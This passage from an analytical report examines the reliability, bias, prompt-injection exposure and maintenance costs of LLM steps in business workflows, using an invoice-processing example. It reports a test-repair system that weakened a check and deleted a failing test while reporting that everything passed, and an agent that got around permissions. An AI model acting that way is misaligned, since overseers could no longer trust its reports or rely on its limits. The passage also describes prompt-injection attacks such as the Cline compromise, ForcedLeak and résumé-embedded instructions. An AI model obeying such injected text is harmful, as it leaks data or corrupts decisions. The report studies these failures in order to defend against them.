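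The company could not just switch the bot off, because it had to route either every fault through the bot or none, and it had already released the staff who used to do the work. It kept the bot running during a repair project that lasted more than a year, at an alleged cost of about $11 million. The story rests on a single account, *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), whose author claims to have seen the events up close. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 194* lists no other report and names neither the company nor the developer. The cost figure is especially uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require the bot to take any forbidden action. The short menu limited what the bot could do to each customer, but the total cost depended on how often it chose the most expensive option and on whether anyone could take over.

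Limiting a model to a few possible answers can also discard information that the model has. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, some with required qualifications removed. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. Yet when the same model could answer only "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted every version of the résumé every time.

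One way to avoid this problem is to have the model extract facts and use code to choose the branch. The invoice model could report whether the invoice shows an order number, and code could then apply a written rule to select the route. Roy and colleagues tested an equivalent approach by asking models whether each qualification was present, absent or unclear. The models reliably detected qualifications that the researchers had added, but detection of those they had removed ranged from 26% to 87% depending on the model. The method therefore helps only if the model can detect missing information, which the company has to test separately.

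### Text that harms or leaks

A schema check can confirm that an email to a vendor has a subject line and fewer than 200 words, but not that its contents are true. Suppose the invoice workflow has a second LLM step that drafts queries to vendors, and the code sends any draft that passes the check. The draft might promise payment by Friday when the company pays in 60 days, or accuse an honest supplier of fraud. Even without an injection, it might quote another vendor's prices from the prompt.

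A model can cause this sort of harm without any tools. In January 2024 the parcel firm DPD disabled its AI chatbot after it swore at a customer and wrote poems criticising the company. According to the OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), the chatbot did this after a software update, while the customer was testing its limits. The damage was mostly embarrassment, but a false statement about a debt or a medical result could do more harm.

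The company can narrow the output by having the model pick one of ten prepared letters, with code filling in the invoice number. That removes the insults and most of the leaks, and the problem is again one of choosing from a menu. But it also removes the main reason to have a language model write letters, which is that it can respond to what the vendor asked.

### Bias across many cases

Suppose the invoice model sends a clerk 4% of invoices from vendors with English-sounding names and 7% of otherwise identical invoices from vendors with foreign-sounding names. If each group submits 10,000 invoices a month, 300 more of the second group's invoices wait for a clerk each month. The workflow permits every one of these decisions, and most would look reasonable to a reviewer, who would notice the difference only by comparing the groups. These percentages are invented, but researchers have closely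 studied the same kind of narrow decision in hiring.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender. The models had to answer yes or no on whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included an instruction against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the settings, the gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

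When the models explained themselves before answering, the gap disappeared if the prompt included only Meta's details, but it returned if the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either, so a company that kept those explanations as an audit trail would not have detected the bias from them.

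The direction of the bias has also changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) collected yes-or-no answers from 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates each, matched except for racially distinctive names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. The newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender. A company that replaces the model in an otherwise unchanged workflow could therefore remove, introduce or reverse a bias.

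In a later test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Roy and colleagues likewise found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes, although some individual scores diverged sharply.

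These results are reassuring about names in plain prompts, but they don't refute Karvonen and Marks, who found gaps only when the prompt resembled a real employer's. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. Karvonen and Marks tested models that are now old, and newer ones may resist the effect of added context. A company can test this by sending matched pairs through its own workflow with its real prompt.

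Besides names, models can be influenced by the order in which candidates appear, which is also irrelevant. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect they measured. Roy and colleagues found the opposite effect. All four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. The invoice workflow avoids this problem because the model reads one invoice at a time.

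### When outsiders' text reaches an LLM step

The failures described so far can happen without an attacker. Several recent security cases did involve one, and in each, an automated process passed text from outsiders to a model. Supporters of fixed workflows can correctly reply that most of these systems broke Dongol's conditions on what runs the plan, what each step can access, and which tools the model keeps after reading untrusted content, but not all of them did.

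The most harmful case involved Cline, a coding assistant. Its developers used a model to sort issues, the problem reports that anyone can file on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker exploited this workflow to get the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026, someone used them to release an unauthorised version that installed another program on users' machines. This version was downloaded about 4,000 times before it was removed, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline described the extra program as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

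Cline's sorting step failed the condition on tools because the model could run commands after reading a stranger's text, although sorting issues only requires choosing a label from a list. The condition on access rights was harder to judge. As Willison (2026) points out, the sorting workflow held none of the publishing credentials, so a reviewer checking its permissions might have approved it. But it shared temporary storage with the workflow that published releases, which gave the attacker a path from one to the other. A company therefore has to check which passwords a step holds, what the step can write to, and who reads it later.

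ForcedLeak was a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform that Noma Security, a company that sells security tools for AI, reported in July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gave its severity score as 9.4 out of 10. An AI agent on the platform read entries from web forms where potential customers leave their details for a sales team. The agent could see customer records and send output to outside addresses, so a malicious form entry could make it leak those records. Noma's researchers demonstrated the flaw, and Salesforce then blocked output to untrusted addresses, according to the news site Salesforce Ben. An LLM step that only sorted sales enquiries would have needed neither the wider records nor a way to send anything. Willison argues that removing the model's ability to send data out is generally the easiest remedy for this class of attack, and it works even if the model follows the injected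 text.

*GitLost* (Levi) describes a similar flaw that Noma found in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. A stranger could obtain material from an organisation's private projects by posting an issue in a public one. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) attributes this to read access across the organisation combined with the ability to post public comments, and reports no confirmed attack outside the demonstration. The excessive read access broke the conditions, but the public comment is harder to fault because replying to issues is a normal job for such a workflow. Limiting what the model could read would have protected the private projects while still letting it reply.

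Attackers may not need an injection. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking*, reports another Noma finding, that outsiders can exploit a workflow's privileged access to internal data with a plain request. The model can behave as its developers intended and still give the data to the wrong person. A fixed order of steps doesn't address this problem, but Dongol's condition on access rights does.

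The reply fails for a simpler set-up. Roy and colleagues put instructions inside résumés that a model could only shortlist or reject. The model had no tools, no private data and no way to send anything, so the test broke none of the conditions. Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed the instructions. Adding a warning to the prompt and specially marking the résumé text greatly reduced this for two of them, but the third, Nemotron-3-Ultra, kept obeying. The researchers also tested improper requests from an organisation's own staff. In all 93 cases where either kind of manipulation changed the decision in the attacker's favour, the model's stated justification had a new fault.

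This behaviour would pass Dongol's integrity test, since an applicant could have got the same "shortlist" by lying about their qualifications. The invoice workflow is better protected because an email that persuades the model to answer "pay" still has to match an order and an account already on file, whereas a recruiter has no comparable record to check an applicant against. When a workflow relies only on the model's judgement, fixed steps limit what a manipulated answer can trigger but do not stop it from deciding the case.

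### If the model has a wrong aim

Everything above assumes the model tries to give the right answer and sometimes fails or is misled. Suppose instead that training left it with a slightly wrong aim, such as maximizing payouts.

Narrow outputs would still limit the damage from each answer. The model could not open a vendor account or email an accomplice, and if the workflow clears its input after every invoice, the model could not carry a plan from one invoice to the next in its working text. The company can also calculate a worst case for the "pay" route. On a $5,000 order, the highest amount that passes is $5,100. If all 20,000 invoices were for $5,000 and the model reported every one at the limit, the company would overpay by $2 million a month. A rule that no payment may exceed the order would prevent this overpayment.

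The workflow limits which answers the model can give, but not which of the permitted answers it chooses, and it gives 20,000 answers a month. A 1% error rate measured on past invoices would be a poor guide to its behaviour, because relying on that rate assumes errors are accidental. The model's aim would also be hard to infer from such narrow answers.

The closest evidence on that last point concerns bias rather than aims. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had models decide mortgage applications, with software that allowed them to output only A for approval or B for denial. Applications that differed only in racially associated names got equal treatment. But inside the main model tested, the difference between the two groups of names grew from layer to layer. When the researchers fed that signal back into the middle layers, nearly all the affected decisions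 flipped in one direction, while the opposite intervention had little effect. They also found that another LLM could adjust the prompt until biased decisions appeared, without ever asking for bias.

The experiment shows that a model can give fair one-letter answers in testing while retaining information that could change those answers under a different prompt. It is not evidence that any model has a hidden aim, because the models were fairly small and the researchers altered their internal workings.

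## How tightly are models constrained in the workflows people build?

The invoice workflow limits the model to four values, gives it three routes and compares the amount with the company's own order. Builders don't have to include any of these constraints. One large public record of what they do include comes from n8n, an open-source platform where users assemble a process by connecting nodes that each do one job, such as reading a spreadsheet or sending an email. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 workflow templates that n8n users had shared publicly. Each template contains at least one LLM component, and the set excludes duplicates and templates with no working logic.

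### Tracing the model's answer to an outside action

n8n saves a workflow as a file that lists its nodes, settings and connections, so Tang and colleagues could follow the paths without running anything. They started at each LLM node and moved forward through up to six connections, looking for an outside action such as sending a message or writing to a database. Then they recorded what lay in between.

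| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, such as a branch or a parser | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No logic and no human gate | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A human gate | 167 | 2.78% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable LLM node | 372 | 6.20% |

In 4,268 of these workflows, the model's output reaches an outside action. In about 4% of those, a person must approve the output first, and in 37% it goes directly to the action.

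The search counted a human gate only if it found an approval node or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". It ignored words like "review" that might only describe the task. It probably missed some gates, but even if it missed two for every one it found, only about 8% of all workflows would have one. The researchers also checked 200 workflows by hand and found that their software had traced the paths correctly.

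### How to read the labels

The study gives each workflow a single label, based on its most controlled path. Suppose a workflow drafts a reply to a customer and sends it through a branch before emailing it, while a second path posts the same text directly to a public page. The study labels the whole workflow as logic-gated. The 26.52% is therefore a low estimate of the share of workflows with at least one direct path, and some of the 167 workflows with a human gate may have other paths that bypass it.

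A step can also count as "logic" without checking the model's answer. For example, a parser that extracts a message from the answer and passes it to the email node counts, even though it would pass on a false promise. The study doesn't count parsers and real checks separately, so we can't tell from the 41.80% how many workflows test the answer.

Other features of the method make the templates look riskier than they are. Writing a row to a spreadsheet counts as an outside action, even though an employee may read the row before anyone acts on it. One template in the study sorts Gmail messages and saves suggested replies as drafts, which a person still has to send. Because the method relies mainly on node types, it can't easily distinguish saving a draft from sending an email.

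The tracing may also miss actions that a model takes through its own tools. At least 19% of the 8,849 AI configurations in the templates include tools, and n8n records these on links separate from the ordinary flow of steps. If an agent uses an attached tool to send an email, the path from model to action may not appear in the results.

Finally, many of these templates are tutorials or starting points, and a company that downloads one may add approvals or remove checks. Each template also counts equally, no matter how often people run it.

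### Most error handling deals with crashes

Of the 6,003 workflows, 1,829 (30%) have some form of error handling. To find out how much of it concerned the model, Tang and colleagues worked backwards from each error-handling node until they reached an LLM, a tool or another error handler. They reached an LLM first in 684 workflows, or 11% of the total.

Even in those 684, the handling mostly responds to a step that fails to run. Across all 5,383 error-handling nodes in the study, 48% had a setting for what to do after an error, such as continuing anyway, 34% retried the step, and 29% produced output even when the normal data was missing, which could pass an empty result to the next step. Some nodes had more than one of these settings. Only 2% were nodes that stop the workflow with an error. If the model misreads a $4,920 invoice as $5,020, the step has still run successfully, so none of these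 settings has any effect.

### Checking form and checking truth

One n8n template in the study does a job similar to the one in the invoice example, with more checks than most of the figures above would lead a reader to expect. A user uploads an invoice to the messaging service Slack, software converts the image to text, and Claude extracts the vendor, amounts and other fields. Code then removes stray formatting, repairs the structure of Claude's answer and puts the numbers into a standard form. It also archives duplicates, compares the remaining invoices with a database of earlier ones, and selects the next step. In ambiguous cases, the workflow refers the invoice to a person on Slack, who can record it as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

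The automatic checks test whether the answer has the right form and fits the existing records, but they don't compare it with the invoice. If the model misreads a new invoice and its answer has the right form, the error goes into the database. If someone uploads the same invoice twice and the model reads the amount differently each time, the duplicate check might miss it, depending on which fields it compares. Claude receives only the converted text, so it can't correct a digit that the conversion got wrong.

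The person on Slack could catch such errors if they opened the invoice and noticed. But the workflow sends them only the ambiguous cases, so they wouldn't see an invoice that the model had confidently misread. Another template in the study sends every draft to an approver and alerts a manager if nobody answers in time. n8n users can copy it as an example of human oversight.

The available checks differ in what they compare the answer with:

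| Check | Compares the answer with | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format repair and schema check | The expected format | $5,020 read from an invoice for $4,920 |
| Duplicate search | Earlier records | A misreading of a new invoice |
| Purchase-order match | The company's own order | A misreading within the 2% tolerance |
| Source check | The place on the page where the value appears | A subtotal taken for the total |

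The gap between correct format and correct values is wider for whole answers than for single values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 met the required schema in 99.3% of its answers but got every value right in only 46.9%. The scoring was harsh, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American", and the model ran with its reasoning switched off. In a clearer example of the problem from the benchmark, the source described someone as a "country music artist" and the answer added "American", which every format check would have accepted.

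If a schema requires a number for the amount, a format check will reject a model's correct report that the invoice shows no total, but accept an invented total. The February 2026 *ExtractBench* scores omissions and invented values separately, because an omission loses true information while an invention adds false information. A company can make a similar distinction by allowing blanks and sending them to a clerk.

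To check whether a value is correct, the workflow has to compare it with the source document. In a second, unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (July 2026), systems must return each value with its page and a box around the words it came from, so a reviewer can check it without searching. Ordinary code could also compare the words in the box with the value. The general-purpose models and coding agents tested did not return word-level boxes, so a builder who wants them needs a specialised extraction service.

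The top-ranked service scored 95.6% for the accuracy of its values and cost 8.1 cents a page, or $1,620 a month for 20,000 one-page invoices. Its vendor also built the benchmark, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% at more than three times the price.

### Evidence from production

Systems in daily use appear more tightly controlled than public templates. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. The survey covered 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 whose builders answered a question about autonomy, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five.

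These numbers measure how many steps can run "until user input is required", in the questionnaire's words, and that input can be something other than human approval. A customer service bot that looks up an order, answers and waits for the next question would count as needing input after two or three steps. The "user" could even be another program. The answers do show that models usually work in short runs, which limits how many steps an error can affect before someone has a chance to respond.

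Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used predefined workflows, and only one let its system explore without constraints, in an isolated environment. But a predefined workflow can still leave the model a good deal of freedom. One insurance system always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but the model decides how to complete each step.

Many of the teams also relied on access rights. Six gave their systems read-only access to data. One of these systems diagnoses outages and proposes a repair, which an engineer then has to carry out. This safeguard doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, and reported that the agent could sometimes get around them when documents and tools had conflicting permissions.

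Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and some companies declined to take part, so careful teams may be overrepresented. The interviews are more than a year old, and the best models were much weaker then. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a later and much larger source, covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems made through its models. About 80% of the calls came from systems with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

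Claude did the classifying and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The sample also leaves out the most constrained systems, because an LLM step without tools, like the invoice reader, makes no tool calls.

The most recent evidence comes from software projects. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched about 197,000 active GitHub projects for automated jobs that call a coding agent and found 9,265 current workflows of this kind. Most review code changes or sort incoming reports, as Cline's did. Of the workflows that start when someone posts an issue or a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% declare what the job's access token may do.

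Builders seem to pay more attention to who can start the model than to what it can do afterwards. Restricting who can start it helps little when a trusted developer starts the job and the model then reads a stranger's text. However, a job that doesn't declare permissions gets the project's defaults, which may already be narrow, and the files don't show what happened when the jobs ran.

Other constraints exist only as instructions to the model. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examines GitHub workflows that people write partly in plain language. Of the workflows labelled in the study, over 93% include constraints, and 9.4% explicitly address prompt injection. A workflow's configuration can enforce limits, but a sentence telling the model what to avoid only guides it, as an agent's written procedures do.

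### How closely practice matches the safety argument

The safety argument depends on a fixed order of steps, which is common. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose a fixed order, and n8n workflows follow one except where they hand control to an agent.

The model's main task is writing text in 31% of the n8n templates, compared with 18% for extracting information and 10% for classification, which call for narrower answers. A schema check can verify little about a drafted email or a social media post. In another 17%, the main task is planning or carrying out steps as an agent, so the model has much of the freedom that a fixed workflow is supposed to remove.

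Human approval steps are rare in templates but seem common in production, though no survey has measured both in the same way. None of these studies counted how often a workflow checks the model's answer against its source document or an independent record such as a purchase order. For a job like paying invoices, that would be the most useful number.

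## What happens when the systems around the workflow change, and what does upkeep cost?

The checks in a workflow fit the process that existed when someone wrote them. Later, the accounting system gets a new version, vendors redesign their invoices, and the purchasing department changes its forms. After each change, someone has to test whether the workflow still works. Companies that use robotic process automation (RPA) have done this work for about ten years.

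### How a bot finds a field

A bot that types invoice amounts into a web page of the accounting system needs a selector, a rule for finding the right box. The selector might use the box's screen position, such as 640 pixels from the left edge and 310 from the top. It might use the label that people see next to the box, or an identifier that a programmer gave the box in the page's code. Or it might describe a route through the page's structure, such as "the second box in the first table". Each kind of selector keeps working after some changes and breaks after others.

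| Change to the page | Screen position | Label | Identifier | Page structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banner pushes the form down | Clicks the wrong spot | Works | Works | Usually works |
| "Amount" becomes "Total" | Works | Finds nothing | Works | Works |
| A "Discount" box appears above the amount | Wrong box | Works | Works | Wrong box |
| Programmers rename the identifiers | Works | Works | Finds nothing | Works |
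| The login page asks for a one-time code | Never reaches the form | Never reaches the form | Never reaches the form | Never reaches the form |

When a selector finds nothing, the bot stops and invoices are delayed, but the failure is visible. If the bot instead types $4,920 into the discount box, no error appears unless the accounting system rejects a discount that large. When the login page changes, every bot that uses the system stops the same morning.

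Small interface changes can break automation scripts. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on desktop automation, warns that reordering buttons or relabelling menus can silently break RPA scripts. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) notes that a change no user would notice can still rearrange a web page's underlying structure.

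Most of the measurements come from software testing, where scripts that click through a website to check that it works depend on selectors in the same way. Kluge and Stocco (2025) report that researchers have identified selectors as the main reason these tests break easily. Tonella (2016), in *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, classified 1,065 breakages across 453 versions of popular web applications. In *Who's to Blame?*, a study of tests on real websites, 81.7% of repaired tests broke again within six months, mostly for similar reasons.

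A selector can also be wrong from the start. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a bot that fetched mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. Some pages contained several frames, which are pages within the page, and the bot took the largest one, which was usually but not always the report. Sometimes it opened a frame that was still loading. Over two rounds the bot made five wrong downloads, although the portal's layout had not changed. The researchers traced the errors to this rule and fixed them.

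### Workflows that avoid the screen

A programming interface lets one program request data or an action from another. The workflow can set the amount on invoice 4471 to $4,920 by sending a request to the accounting system, without having to find the box on the page, so redesigning the page doesn't affect the request.

Programming interfaces still change. Their owners rename fields, withdraw old versions and let passwords expire. But a request for a field that no longer exists usually returns an error identifying the problem, and owners often announce changes in advance because other software depends on the interface. A change in what a field means is harder to notice. If the amount field starts to include tax, every request still succeeds, but the 2% check compares an amount with tax to an order without it.

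Many companies automate through the screen because they have no alternative. The laboratory portal in the study by Schulz and colleagues had no connection to the doctor's system and no button for downloading a report, so the researchers had to use its print function. *A framework for implementing robotic process automation projects* (Herm, Janiesch and colleagues, 2022) describes automation through the screen as quick and cheap but less robust, and perhaps only a temporary measure until the company can connect its systems properly.

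For the invoice workflow, the choice between programming interfaces and the screen matters more than whether the workflow contains a language model. The company avoids most of the failures in the table if it builds the workflow on programming interfaces, but remains exposed to all of them if it adds a language model step to an existing bot that works through the screen.

### What people who work with bots report

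Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024), in *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, interviewed six consultants about the difficulties of introducing RPA. The consultants described upkeep as a constant problem. When a system's screens change, somebody has to correct the bot's code, and one consultant said that repeated changes in the source data could "ruin the business case". Another said that a patch to SAP, the business software many large companies run on, affects the bots that use it. A third said that an interface between systems "does not change", which is too strong, though such interfaces are generally more stable than screens.

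The interviews took place in the summer of 2021 and lasted a little over five hours in total. Five of the six people interviewed were external consultants, who may leave before a bot has been running for long. The interviews are good evidence of how bots break, but six people are too few to establish how often, and Kraus and colleagues do not try to generalise from them.

For the master's thesis *Risks of Robotic Process Automation* (2022), Brites collected as many sources as possible in a multivocal review, which includes blogs, white papers and other non-academic material. From 107 documents, Brites listed 88 risks in nine categories. The list is useful for finding out what could go wrong. However, the number of documents that mention a risk measures how much people write about it, and several documents may repeat the same original claim.

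Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, interviewed professionals at various companies about RPA in accounting. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, they found that companies often underestimate the full cost of bots, including maintenance and security, and use them as a "Band-Aid" for faults in the underlying systems. *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?* adds that maintenance can become a heavy burden once an organisation has many bots, and offers 11 guidelines for reducing it.

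These studies used different methods and agree that upkeep is costly and easy to overlook.

### Where the "30–50% of projects fail" figure comes from

Articles about RPA often state that 30% to 50% of projects fail. The earliest version of this claim appears to be in *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure in which the consulting firm EY wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial RPA projects fail. The brochure doesn't say how many projects EY had seen or what counted as failure. It does say that companies often called EY in after a first attempt had failed, so EY probably saw a higher share of failures than a random sample would contain. EY was also selling help with avoiding such failures.

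The claim became firmer as it spread. In November 2019, EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* described the firm's observation as "an EY study". In 2022, Herm and colleagues wrote that up to 50% of initial implementations "are estimated to fail", citing a 2019 paper by two other researchers. Kraus and colleagues then cited Herm's group for the statement that around 50% of RPA projects fail. By then the lower end of the range and the word "initial" had disappeared.

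Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017) was much more positive than EY's account from about the same time. It reported that RPA was meeting or exceeding expectations, with figures of 92% for improved compliance and 59% for cost reduction. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can abandon its first project and be pleased with a later one. EY was describing first attempts, while Deloitte was reporting on organisations that had got as far as using RPA.

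EY's figure is reasonable evidence that many early projects disappointed the companies that paid for them, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often a working bot will stop, or how often a workflow with an LLM step will fail. EY listed ten common causes of failure, such as having no business case, choosing an overly complex process and giving staff too little training. None of them was a change to a system's screens, although one was neglecting to plan who would run the bots after launch.

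### An estimate of the repair work

A rough calculation is more useful here than a failure rate. Suppose a company has 50 bots, each of which uses three systems. Each system changes twice a year in a way that breaks the bot, and each repair takes eight hours, including diagnosis and testing:

50 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 2,400 hours a year.

That is 300 repairs a year, or almost six a week, which is somewhat more work than one full-time job. All four numbers are assumptions, but the rate of two breaking changes a year can be compared with *Who's to Blame?*. If breakages arrive at a steady rate, a test with an 81.7% chance of breaking within six months breaks about 3.4 times a year. Public websites probably change more often than accounting systems, so two breaking changes a year is plausible for office software.

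The total depends heavily on what the bots share. If all 50 use the same three systems, the company faces only six changes a year, but each one breaks all 50 bots. Repairing them takes 400 hours, which would occupy two people for five weeks while the bots' normal work piles up. If the bots also share a single component for each system, such as one login routine, one repair fixes all of them, and repairs take 48 hours a year instead of 2,400.

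The estimate leaves out the cost of wrong entries a bot made before anyone noticed the change. It also leaves out the time staff spend doing the bot's work by hand while it is down.

### What auditors found when they checked the savings

Upkeep of 2,400 hours for 50 bots is 48 hours per bot. Whether that is a lot depends on how much time each bot saves, and two US government audits show how unreliable figures for time saved can be.

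In its financial report for 2020, GSA claimed without support that more than 70 bots saved 240,000 hours a year. That is about 3,400 hours per bot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. If each bot did save that much, 48 hours of upkeep would be about 1.4% of the savings. In November 2023 the GSA Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency measure the hours each bot saved in a way others could check, and record what each bot cost to develop.

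The June 2026 follow-up accepted GSA's corrective steps but gave no new figure for the savings. GSA now has a better way of measuring, though its original claim remains unsupported.

Only seven of the 14 reported bots at the housing department, HUD, were in use, according to the inspector general's report, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (HUD OIG, 2023). Of the other seven, two had never gone into use and their offices had abandoned them, three were finished but unused, and two were parts of a process that the users counted as a single bot.

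HUD overstated its savings because its technology office relied on estimates users made before development and didn't measure the savings afterwards. One bot was supposed to save 2,100 hours a year by emailing survey forms to grant recipients. HUD then scaled back the project, and the expected saving fell to 24 hours a year, but HUD still counted 2,100 in its total. HUD also spent at least $489,885 on a bot that would save 100 hours a year by sending reminders about overdue security training.

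The seven working bots saved an average of 145 hours each. If each needed the 48 hours of upkeep in the estimate above, upkeep would take up a third of the savings. HUD had also developed four bots that it expected to save less than 30 hours a year each, which is less than the estimated upkeep for one bot. The department did not track upkeep, so it could not have made this comparison.

Contractors had built HUD's bots and largely kept them running, but the department let their contract lapse in March 2022. That left two staff members to maintain them, both with other duties and limited training in RPA. HUD OIG found that the department's staff could not properly maintain the existing bots if the bots stopped working or needed changes.

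### Bots that repair themselves

An LLM step removes some of this work, because a model that can read a redesigned invoice needs no selector for the total. A model can also find buttons by their meaning. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) describes a system that looks for the main action button in a checkout form rather than for a fixed identifier. It recovered from 67% of errors by itself, a clear improvement on a script that stops, but it left a third for a person to handle.

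Self-repair does not always need a language model. In *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026), researchers planted an outdated selector in a test, and the software tried a series of fixed search methods until it found a replacement on the page. The repair took less than a second, but a single planted fault can't show how often such repairs pick the wrong element. For a bot that enters payments, a wrong repair is worse than none, because the bot would type into the wrong box instead of stopping.

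The most worrying evidence comes from a system that could change its own checks. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) examined 300 reports from a prototype in which LLMs wrote tests for a large business application, ran them and repaired the ones that failed. The tests fell into ten groups. Seven groups eventually passed, after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair, but some of that success was false. One test had required a value to equal 5, and the system rewrote it to accept almost any value other than zero or nothing. In another group, after several failed repairs, the system deleted the failing test and reported that everything had passed.

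According to Lee, this happened because the system had no record of what each test was for. Its only signal was whether the test passed, and a weaker test passes more easily. An equivalent repair in the invoice workflow would replace "the amount is within 2% of the order" with "the amount is not zero", which would get the workflow running smoothly again but remove the constraint that made it safe.

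Lee studied one prototype, which performed poorly overall partly because it produced no usable test in a single run of 113 reports. A stronger model would fail less often, but the underlying problem would remain if passing were still the only thing that counted. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks. A company could apply the same rule to its workflows by letting the repair software edit selectors but not checks. It could then run the repaired workflow on old invoices with known results before using it for real payments.

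### When the model itself changes

A workflow made only of ordinary code can run for years untouched if the systems around it stay the same. An LLM step that calls a model on its developer's servers needs upkeep even then, because developers withdraw old versions. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. A company can use that time to choose a replacement, adjust the prompts and test the result. If it misses the notice, its workflow stops when the model is retired.

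Here too, a failure that stops the workflow is easy to notice. Some developers also offer a general model name that always points to the latest version, and a company that uses one can get different answers without changing its own code. The new version might write dates in another order or propose "send to a clerk" more often. If it writes "$4,920.00" where the old one wrote "4920", the schema check may reject every invoice. That would be annoying but safe, whereas the same check would not catch a small increase in misread amounts.

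Such changes matter in practice. DPD's chatbot misbehaved after a software update. In hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, the direction of bias differed between older and newer models, which suggests that replacing a model can also change a workflow's results.

The remedy is to test again after every change, which takes more invoices than one might expect. Suppose the old model misreads 1% of invoices and the new one 2%. On 20,000 invoices a month, that is the difference between 200 errors and 400. On a test set of 300 invoices, it is the difference between about three errors and six, which could easily be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of invoices needed to test each model is roughly

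n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With rates of 1% and 2%, *n* is about 2,300. One good run is also weak evidence because models can vary between runs. An agent that Schulz and colleagues tested missed five of 71 medical reports in one round and none a week later, with the same patients and an unchanged portal.

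The team also needs to know the right answer for each test invoice. At first this is easy, because clerks have already recorded the amounts on last year's invoices. After the workflow has run for a while, most of the recent records come from the model and include its mistakes, so someone has to read a fresh sample by hand. At one minute per invoice, 2,300 invoices take about 38 hours. If the company had 50 workflows with an LLM step, and each needed its own sample, one change of model would take about 1,900 hours of reading, not far below the estimated 2,400 hours for repairing selectors.

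The real cost could be much lower. A team can reuse a sample until the invoices change, and it needs far fewer invoices for a step where an occasional error does little harm. A company can also run a model with publicly available weights on its own machines, where no provider can withdraw it, but it then has to maintain the machines and forgo the improvements in newer models. In each case, though, an LLM step replaces some selector repair with retesting. Retesting is easier to neglect because an overdue test doesn't stop the workflow, as a broken selector often does.

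### Constraints that no longer fit the process

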